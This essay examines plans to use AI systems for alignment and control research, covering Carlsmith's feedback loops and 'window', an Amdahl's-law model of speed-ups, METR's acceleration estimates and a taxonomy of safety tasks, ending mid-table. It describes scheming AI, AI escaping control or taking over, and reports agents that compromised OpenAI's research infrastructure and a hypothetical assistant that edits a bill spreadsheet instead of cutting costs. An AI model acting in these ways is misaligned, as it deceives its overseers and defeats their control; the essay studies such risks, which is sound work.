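# Using powerful AI systems to accelerate safety and control research

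## What is the plan, and where did it come from?

Several AI companies and many AI safety researchers want AI systems to do much of the research that would make stronger AI systems safe. People call this idea automated alignment research or, more broadly, "AI for AI safety". Its supporters expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building their own successors, and they doubt that human safety researchers could keep up. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a version of the plan in 2022. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to carry it out, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, describe automated research as a possible route to safer AI. Critics object that the plan would give the most delicate job in the field to systems that nobody yet knows how to trust.

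### Alignment, control, scheming and research agents

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. If a family asks an AI assistant to bring down its heating bill, an aligned assistant looks for a cheaper tariff and turns the boiler down at night, while a misaligned one might edit the spreadsheet where the family records its bills. The word concerns motives rather than skill or morals, as the online publication Transformer points out in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026). An aligned system can still fail because it isn't clever enough, and a system that runs a phishing fraud for a criminal is aligned with the criminal.

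*Control* means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is not aligned. Similarly, a shop that hires a stranger can put a camera over the till and leave the key to the safe with the manager, and both precautions work whether or not the stranger is honest.

*Scheming* is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many employees polish their work to get a good performance review, but a scheming employee wants the company to fail, does excellent work while anyone is checking, and sabotages the company where no reviewer will look. Ordinary review catches a fair number of honest mistakes and some attempts to impress, but few workplaces have designed their reviews to catch a scheming employee.

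A *research agent* is an AI system that plans research steps, such as writing code and training models, carries them out with tools, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum for findings, storage for code, and a server that scored every idea they tried. Anthropic calls agents like these automated alignment researchers, or AARs.

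*Safety research* covers work on alignment, control, and measuring the risk an AI system poses. *Capabilities* are what a system can do, whether or not it is safe.

### Why people alone may be too slow

The argument for the plan starts from the observation that AI systems already help to build AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks agents still do badly to limit the overall pace. But the argument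 requires only that AI is speeding up AI development, and both companies agree that it is.

Safety research, meanwhile, has a small workforce. Transformer cites an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. A company can copy an AI system and run the copies all night, which it cannot do with its alignment team. If AI labour drives capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone knows about keeping them safe should widen.

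So safety research needs AI labour too. As Joe Carlsmith says in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), this conclusion holds only if the safety problem requires a lot of work and developers are unwilling or unable to hold capabilities back for long. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic on the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, has written the fullest defence of the plan. He does not treat the need for AI labour as evidence that the labour will be good, and most of his essay is about ways it could go wrong: people might be unable to tell sound alignment research from unsound, the AI systems might scheme, or companies might not put in the time, data and computing power.

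### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the *capability loop*, access to increasingly capable AI systems drives further progress in capabilities. In the *safety loop*, safe access to those systems helps people handle more capable ones safely.

Suppose a company sets many copies of its model, A, to work on training code. The next model, B, arrives sooner and does the same job better, which completes one turn of the capability loop. The company could also set copies of A to work on tests for hidden deception. Once those tests are good enough, the company has grounds for trusting B with harder safety research, and B can help prepare for the next model, C. But if B arrives before the tests are ready, the company has no safe way to use B for safety work, though it can still use B to build C. Only one of Carlsmith's two definitions includes the word "safe", and much of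 the plan's difficulty comes from that requirement.

Carlsmith worries most about a scenario in which the capability loop speeds up sharply while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour. His preceding essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), gives two ways for the safety loop to prevent this. Safety work can outpace capabilities, so that developers always know how to handle their strongest system. AI labour can also help people restrain capabilities, for instance by improving forecasts of danger or the technology for checking that rivals keep an agreement to slow down. The drawback of restraint is that a developer that stops making stronger AI systems also stops getting stronger AI help with safety research.

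One commenter under that essay objected that the picture is too simple. Each developer has its own most capable system and its own limit on what it can run safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The two limits also don't move independently, since most things a developer does will shift both. Carlsmith replied that he had noted these complications in earlier work and had chosen simplicity. The objection still has some force. The loops describe a single developer fairly well, but a careful company that keeps its own two loops in balance doesn't make a careless competitor's system safe.

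### The window

The plan depends on a *window* between when AI systems can greatly speed up safety research and when they become too capable to supervise with the methods available. Carlsmith calls nearly the same thing the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In it, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety, if people can get them to do the work, but are unable to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

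The window opens when AI systems become capable enough to help with safety research and, if nothing else changes, closes when they become too capable to use safely. Better monitoring and tighter computer security keep it open longer by letting people work safely with more capable systems, and AI labour can help to build both. Slower capabilities progress also makes the window last longer. The window may open at different times for different tasks. For example, AI systems might become useful for negotiating agreements between developers before they become useful for alignment research.

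Carlsmith gives one reason to expect such a window. An AI system able to escape human control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, so somebody should have such a system for at least some time before any loss of control. This gives little indication of how long that time would be. Carlsmith also lists three ways the window could be of no use. AI systems might become dangerous before or just as they become useful. Progress might be so fast that developers pass through the window before they get much done. Or the window might be long enough and the AI systems able enough, but people might still fail to get good safety research out of them.

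After the window closes, people can still use AI systems for safety research, but they will have to rely on systems that could take over choosing not to do so. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone" and thinks developers should enter it only after enough progress on shaping AI motives.

The window also matters for deciding when to slow down. Pausing during the window, rather than before it opens, gives a great many AI systems time to do safety research alongside human researchers, which seems to favour waiting. Carlsmith doesn't think this case is conclusive, because early restraint could give governments and companies practice that makes later restraint easier, and because people have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards danger while promising to stop just in time.

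### From a blog post to company plans

In March 2022 Leike published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The title borrows a software term, minimum viable product (MVP), which means the simplest version of a product that is useful. Human researchers might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment, so Leike suggested building an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike thought the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that an alignment MVP would let organisations turn money and computing power into research.

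Leike also relied on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. He made this claim in 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Researchers can often recognise a good idea that they could never have thought of themselves. If so, people can supervise AI researchers that produce far more than people could. Carlsmith agrees about research that people can test by experiment or check by formal proof, but he is much less confident about arguments that people can assess only by thinking about them.

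OpenAI took up the idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and pledged computing power to the team's goal of solving the alignment of *superintelligence* (AI systems much smarter than humans) within four years. Training AI systems to behave well usually depends on people judging their output, and OpenAI did not expect people to be able to do this for superintelligent systems. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it at great scale to align more capable systems step by step.

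The team planned three kinds of work to align that first AI researcher. It would use AI systems to help people evaluate tasks too hard for them to judge unaided, and study how training on easier tasks carries over to tasks people cannot supervise. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

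The team collapsed before its mid-2027 deadline. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and still has the same goal. In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, he describes an automated alignment researcher as "in sight" and expects it to emerge from a series of small improvements to existing models. He reports that Anthropic's models became markedly better aligned during 2025, as measured by automated audits in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. But he calls this alignment in "easy mode", because people can still read and understand the systems' work, and he warns that automated research might leave little time for the harder problem.

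Anthropic has since tried parts of the plan. In August 2026 it wrote that automated alignment post-training, in which AI agents devise the late training that corrects a model's behaviour, could soon become practical. It added that its tests only approximate misalignment in real use, and that it had not checked whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

In 2023, OpenAI wanted to build an automated *alignment* researcher. In September 2026, it said that it wanted an automated AI researcher that would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and that it aimed to have one by March 2028. OpenAI reasons that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is surely true, but the same system would then drive both loops, and the speed of each would depend on the work OpenAI gave it. OpenAI says that it cannot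 assume safety will keep pace, and it commits to slowing or stopping if it finds the risk unacceptable.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all claim that their frontier models have already contributed to their own development, Transformer reports. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says the companies fear humanity will get "left in the dust" unless AI takes on safety work. Outside the companies, Fortune (2026) found that some people hope self-improving AI will bring a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the self-improvement itself.

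### Why an AI researcher may be an easier goal than a safe superintelligence

In his essay, Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" but defines it more strictly, as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the alignment research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and then finish the work with its help.

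Part of his case is almost purely logical. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at top human level, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems presumably would too. Building an MVP therefore can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also do it with capable and trustworthy help. Even if they couldn't do it alone, they might be able to build an MVP and succeed with its help.

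This shows only that an MVP is *no harder*. Carlsmith's belief that it is much easier is a judgement. He expects superintelligence to bring difficulties that a human-level system would not. Checking research of top human quality, perhaps with AI assistance, should be much easier than checking research far beyond any human. An automated researcher also may not need long-term goals, since it could work on limited tasks with near-term targets, and without long-term goals it would have less reason to scheme. Leike similarly argues that alignment researchers would be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher was doing, because alignment is their own field.

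Building the helper first makes sense when the job is very hard to do alone, the helper would contribute a great deal, and the helper is much easier to build than the job is to do. Carlsmith thinks alignment fits this description, though he grants that some jobs don't, and that nobody should invent a robot to fold one basket of laundry. People can stay involved once they have the helper, since an MVP may still need human supervision to be safe. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which it no longer does.

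Opponents deny that the helper is so much easier to build, because they think nearly all the difficulty of alignment lies in making an AI system that is both trustworthy and as good as the best researchers. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say that plans of this kind have an "ordering error" because people must achieve alignment before they can safely use AI systems to achieve it. They add that in these plans the problem gets solved at some point without anyone saying how. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, has a more empirical objection. He told Transformer that AI systems mostly behaving well as chatbots and limited assistants is very little evidence about how they will behave with more independence and greater capability.

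Herd's point weakens the most encouraging evidence on Leike's side, the improving audit results, because those results concern the kind of system that people can still supervise. It weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because that argument requires good behaviour only from a supervised AI researcher at about human level. The central disagreement between the two sides is how large a step separates the assistants of 2026 from that researcher. Nobody has yet built such a researcher and shown that people can trust it.

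Carlsmith thinks that even if both routes fail, automated research short of a full MVP would be worth having, because it could produce evidence of the danger and give people a reason to stop.

### The alternatives

Carlsmith names several ways the world might manage without automated alignment research. One is that alignment turns out to be easy enough for a modest amount of human work to solve. Some researchers have moved towards this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models gain a fair understanding of human values from the human text they train on, and that AI has improved smoothly enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut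 his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Leike, Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, all gave Transformer much the same answer, that the hard part is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has tried yet. That seems right, since the good news so far comes from systems whose work people can check. This news makes the problem more likely to be easy than it looked ten years ago, but Dalrymple's lower figure is still a 5% chance of extinction.

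Carlsmith also does not want to count on AI advancing slowly enough for human researchers to finish in time, and he observes that people have little control over how hard the problem is or how fast the technology naturally moves. The companies are planning for fast progress. OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is less than two years away, and Anthropic expects that, if current trends hold, AI systems could handle tasks in 2027 that take a skilled person weeks. The companies have a stake in these forecasts, but they are also spending money to make them come true.

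Governments and companies could also gain time through a sustained global pause or slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing so that alignment research can keep up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026). Carlsmith supports restraint but doubts that the world will manage much of it.

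OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how difficult a pause would be. After finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put extra security restrictions on one model, Astra. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. If restrictions on one model inside one company mostly move the work elsewhere, a pause across rival companies and countries would need much wider coverage and would have to last far longer than two weeks.

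The remaining alternative is *enhanced human labour*, which means making people better or faster at research. This could be done by connecting brains to computers, by other biological means, or by whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Its attraction is that an enhanced human might have human values from the start, whereas developers have to instil them in an AI system. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, held that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

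Carlsmith is sympathetic, but most of these technologies would take a long time to develop, and any that still rely on a biological brain would retain much of its slowness. Brain emulation avoids that limit, and AI systems could help develop it. But he expects that developers would still have to hold back AI capabilities considerably in the meantime, so a world unable to pause could not rely on emulation.

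He also does not offer automated alignment research as a replacement for a pause. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rush all of it while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, even if the AI researchers are trustworthy.

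## How much faster would safety research have to go?

Safety research would have to speed up more than capabilities research, probably by a good deal. If AI systems made both five times as fast, the safety work would take a fifth of the time, but the time available for it would also shrink to about a fifth, so researchers would be no closer to finishing before it ran out. How much more speedup is needed depends on how much safety work remains and how much time would be available at the old pace, and nobody knows either. Hypothetical numbers can still show which quantities matter most, and by November 2026 there were some measurements of how fast capabilities research is speeding up.

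### A simple model

Suppose that people working without AI would need ten years to finish a programme of safety research. AI systems can take on a share of that work, *f*, and do it *k* times as fast as people would. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, still goes at human pace. The whole programme then goes *s* times as fast, where

*s* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and first used it to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors can share only part of the work.

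The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, and AI systems make the work they can speed up 50 times faster (*k* = 50). If they can speed up 80% of the work, that part takes about two months, people take two years over the rest, and the programme lasts about 2.2 years, an overall speedup (*s*) of about 4.6. If they can speed up 95% of it, people have only six months of work left and the programme takes about eight months (*s* is about 14.5).

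Faster AI systems would barely shorten the first programme. Even if they worked infinitely fast, people would still need two years for their part. Moving another 15% of the work from people to AI systems would save about a year and a half.

Suppose the window would last *T* years if capabilities kept improving at their old pace. The window closes when AI systems reach a certain level of capability, so if capabilities improve *c* times as fast, it lasts *T*/*c* years. With *T* = 3 and *c* = 2, it lasts 18 months. The first programme finishes about eight months after the window closes, and the second finishes more than nine months before.

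In general, a programme that would take people *W* years fits the window if *W*/*s* is no more than *T*/*c*, so *s* must be at least *c* × *W*/*T*. In the example, that is 2 × 10/3, or about 6.7. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities equally, *s* and *c* cancel and the condition becomes *W* ≤ *T*, so people could meet the deadline only if they could have met it without any AI help. Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive is therefore, on its own, of very little use in judging whether the plan will work.

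The model leaves a lot out. Safety work that people finish before the window opens reduces *W*, and a pause in capabilities lengthens the window. AI systems also improve during the window, so *f* and *k* would rise. A programme that runs out of time may still have finished its most useful parts. Even with these factors included, the work people still have to do themselves soon takes up nearly all the time.

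The share *f* must also be a share of the time people would have taken to do the work. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but that doesn't make *f* 0.8, because writing code is only part of research.

### What keeps the human share large

Human review is currently the most visible limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produces more of Anthropic's code, checking it has become the constraint, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. According to Anthropic's report on its own staffing, described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, engineers commit code (save finished changes to the shared codebase) about five times as often as they did six months earlier. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

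Agents in that study spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, decisions or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Agents that worked twice as fast would therefore shorten a typical session by only about 10%. The waiting means that human attention is scarce, although it is less wasteful than it sounds because an idle agent costs little and a person can keep several going at once. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

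A company writing ordinary software could decide to check its code less. This is harder to justify in safety research, where people check the work partly because they don't yet know whether they can trust the AI systems that did it.

OpenAI's figures also show that agents still depend on people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' requests turned out. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

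Some delays come from limited computing power rather than from people. How long a training run takes depends on the available chips, however quickly an agent wrote the code. To find out whether a model's good behaviour survives a month of further training, researchers have to train it for that month. More chips can shorten the wait, up to a point, but researchers have to compete with other projects for them.

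Experiments that must follow one another cause a similar problem. If each of six experiments takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes twelve weeks whether one agent is working on it or a thousand. The agents could run every possible follow-up at once instead of waiting for each result, but even with only two possible results at each step, that would take 63 experiments instead of six.

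AI systems may also speed up some kinds of thinking much less than others. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that alignment research is mostly limited by *formalisation*, which means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study. For example, a researcher might need to define deception clearly enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. He expects AI systems to help by suggesting many possible definitions for people to judge, and guesses that this will make the work about twice as fast, with no large jump within 18 months. This is a personal forecast, and he says the quantitative evidence is thin.

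The formula can include several kinds of work, each with its own speedup. Suppose AI systems do 70% of a programme fifty times as fast, help people do another 20% twice as fast, and make no difference to the last 10%. Although AI would help with 90% of the work, the programme would go only about 4.7 times as fast, much like the 80% programme that missed the window.

### How much of the research AI systems do now

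In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale, from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

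By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

The index shows a rapid change in who does what, but it doesn't give *f* or *k*. AL3 work may also have sped up, so *f* could be far above 26%. But Claude could lead a task and still leave the supervisor with so much checking that the task takes nearly as long as before.

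OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher who runs them also reached a record high, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot as well. OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

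Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing on the website of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses this figure to estimate how much more research each person is getting done. If the code is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

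If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and people used to spend half their time on each, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. People would have twice as much time for the other work, which would need only twice as much code. For the amount of code to grow eightfold, coding would need to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. So either coding was an unusually large part of the work, or people found ways to use extra code in place of other effort.

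Another possibility is that much of the extra code is worth less. A commenter on Kwa's post described this happening in product work, where his team could test ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa's conclusion depends on this not being the main explanation, and he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

### How fast capabilities are speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best available estimate of *c*. METR spent 11 weeks studying data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between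 1.3 and 3.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause this. It tentatively estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions.

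*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Epoch AI, however, found that the best score across all companies began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Both can be true, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Epoch AI tracked whichever company was ahead.

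Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people gave their answers with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. The baselines also differ, because employees compared their productivity with what it would be without AI, while METR compared Anthropic with a period when its staff already had AI help. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because of the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed.

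In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automates it. The formula supports this objection. If AI does just over half the work fifty times as fast, the overall pace doubles, even if people do the rest as before.

The largest weakness of METR's report is that outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason for secrecy, though secrecy also suits a company about to sell shares to the public.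 According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, and its own team disagreed about parts of the evidence.

Anthropic's published estimates put the speed-up at less than twofold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 as implying at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He promised a separate analysis from the company.

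METR's range makes a large difference to the ten-year programme and three-year window in the example:

| Capabilities speed-up (*c*) | Window | Safety speed-up needed (*s*) | Share of work needed if AI does it 50 times as fast | Share needed if AI does it 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 28 months | 4.3 | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 18 months | 6.7 | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 12 months | 10 | 92% | 100% |

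At 1.3, the programme in which AI systems speed up 80% of the work finishes about two months early. At 1.4, the figure that includes other companies' models, it finishes a few days late. The same programme could therefore succeed or fail within the range METR considers plausible, even before accounting for uncertainty about how much safety work there is.

### The missing figure for safety research

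No company or outside evaluator appears to have published an estimate of *s*, the speed-up in safety research as a whole. Experiments with automated alignment researchers test agents on particular problems, so they don't show how much sooner a whole research programme would finish. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic has published the share of its research computing power that goes to safety, but that share doesn't measure how fast the research produces results. According to the website Globaia, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

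There are reasons to expect AI to speed up safety research less than capabilities research, though there is no direct measure of the difference. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks where answers are harder to check. Capabilities researchers can often measure progress by whether a score went up. Safety researchers can sometimes do the same, but they may also have to decide whether a high score on an honesty test means that the model is honest.

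To fit the window, safety research has to gain more than capabilities research. Carlsmith argues that many capabilities problems are also hard to evaluate, so the same difficulty should slow both kinds of research, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But a difficulty that slows both equally doesn't help safety research gain more.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

So far, *c* has been fixed in the model. But better AI systems could speed up the research that produces still better ones. In that case *c* could keep rising, but only if each round of improvement adds more speed than the next round needs.

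Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model. That model makes research 1.5 times as fast, but its successor takes 1.2 times as much work to develop because the easy improvements are gone. The successor then arrives in 9.6 months, and if the pattern holds, the model after that takes 7.7. If research instead becomes 1.2 times as fast and each new model takes 1.5 times as much work, the gaps grow to 15 months and then almost 19, even though AI systems still help at every step. A real speed-up today could therefore be followed by either shorter or longer gaps between models.

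METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't assess it. For now, there is good evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but only weak evidence about whether it will keep accelerating.

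### When the window might open and close

Forecasters mostly predict when AI systems will be able to do certain work, so their dates are only indirect evidence about the window. An automated researcher would help open the window, and systems that can design their own successors without people (full *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI) could nearly close it.

Mowshowitz has one of the shortest timelines. He thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that companies or governments could stop the work. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, is only a little later. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's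 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes AI companies will slow down voluntarily.

In March 2026, Africa extrapolated the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. If that length kept doubling every seven months, as in the older trend, they would handle tasks of about two and a half days by April 2027. With a doubling time of 129 days, they would handle tasks of four to five days, and with 90 days, tasks of 15 to 18 days. With the 129-day doubling time, he expects people to be able to hand over open-ended machine-learning experiments by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle. The safety work he considers most important would still depend on people, while AI systems would do more and more of the work that also improves capabilities.

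Before METR's report, it was reasonable to think, as Todd did in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He suggested that a recent jump in performance on agentic tasks (tasks in which a system takes many steps on its own) might have come from an unusually large increase in training computing power that companies couldn't sustain. METR's findings are evidence against computing power as the explanation for Anthropic's overall speed-up, but they don't settle what caused the jump on agentic tasks.

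Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz the METR team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either. Well-informed people who expected a small effect found a larger one, which is some evidence for faster forecasts. It doesn't show that the fastest forecast is right, because METR studied one company, on tasks that are relatively easy to check, over about a year.

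If progress is slower than Mowshowitz expects, human researchers gain time both before and during the window, and *W* falls. If progress keeps accelerating, the window shortens further. For example, if *c* is 2 when the window opens and doubles over the following year, a window that would have lasted three years at the old pace closes after a little over 12 months, rather than the 18 months it would last if *c* stayed at 2. The programme in which AI systems do 95% of the work fifty times as fast would still fit, but only if it started within the first four months.

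## Which parts of safety and control work can AI systems do?

AI systems already do most of the routine technical work in safety research, including coding, running standard tests and doing the first review of long records of what a model did. They also help interpret experiments and prove theorems, but people still choose the questions, design the measurements and judge whether a result is valuable. Researchers categorize the work in several ways, each of which shows a different reason why some tasks are hard to automate.

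### Four ways to divide the work

Leike separates *crisp* tasks from *fuzzy* ones. A task is crisp if there is a clear way to tell whether somebody has done it well, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. Choosing which experiment to run next is fuzzy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that human judgement is systematically wrong on the fuzzy tasks that are hardest to supervise, so asking more people may not help. Some tasks are fuzzy partly because nobody can safely test the result, a problem that *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes. For example, a developer can't safely give a very powerful system the chance to seize control just to see whether it would.

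Leike says most alignment research is not very crisp and evaluating it takes *research taste*, a sense of which questions and results matter. But in *Alignment is not solved* he names several areas with a usable score. Automated audits measure how well released models behave, and automated attacks measure how well control methods hold up. Where a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, researchers can measure how much of the stronger model's full ability the training brings out. In other areas, Leike would write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to cheat. He admits Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress.

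Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In *number-go-up* work, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In *normal science*, they ask whether an experiment was sound, what an explanation predicts, and whether it fits the data. He includes mathematics in normal science because people are good at checking it. In *conceptual research*, as in philosophy, they can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

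These categories don't depend on how much insight the work took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its equations and test its predictions. Research can also change category. Work on deceptive AI was mostly theoretical until models became capable enough for experiments.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts alignment work by purpose. *Empirical research* uses experiments to learn what affects alignment. *Conceptual research* works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. *Direct alignment work* makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt classes test design as conceptual research, although the people who run experiments usually design the tests too. He thinks AI systems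 could easily automate empirical research but leave test design undone.

It also matters whether AI systems automate a pipeline or the research itself. A pipeline is a procedure that people have designed, such as writing a thousand test conversations, running them and scoring the replies. An AI system can do every step without deciding what to test or why. Automating the research means handing over those decisions too.

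Seven common tasks fall roughly as follows:

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Carlsmith's category | Cotton-Barratt's category | Pipeline or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a model to score better on an existing honesty test | Crisp | Number-go-up | Direct | Pipeline if people chose the method |
| Monitor an agent for signs of sabotage | Crisp if people planted the sabotage | Number-go-up | Direct, loosely | Pipeline |
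| Audit a new model for misconduct | Partly crisp | Number-go-up and normal science | Empirical or direct | Pipeline |
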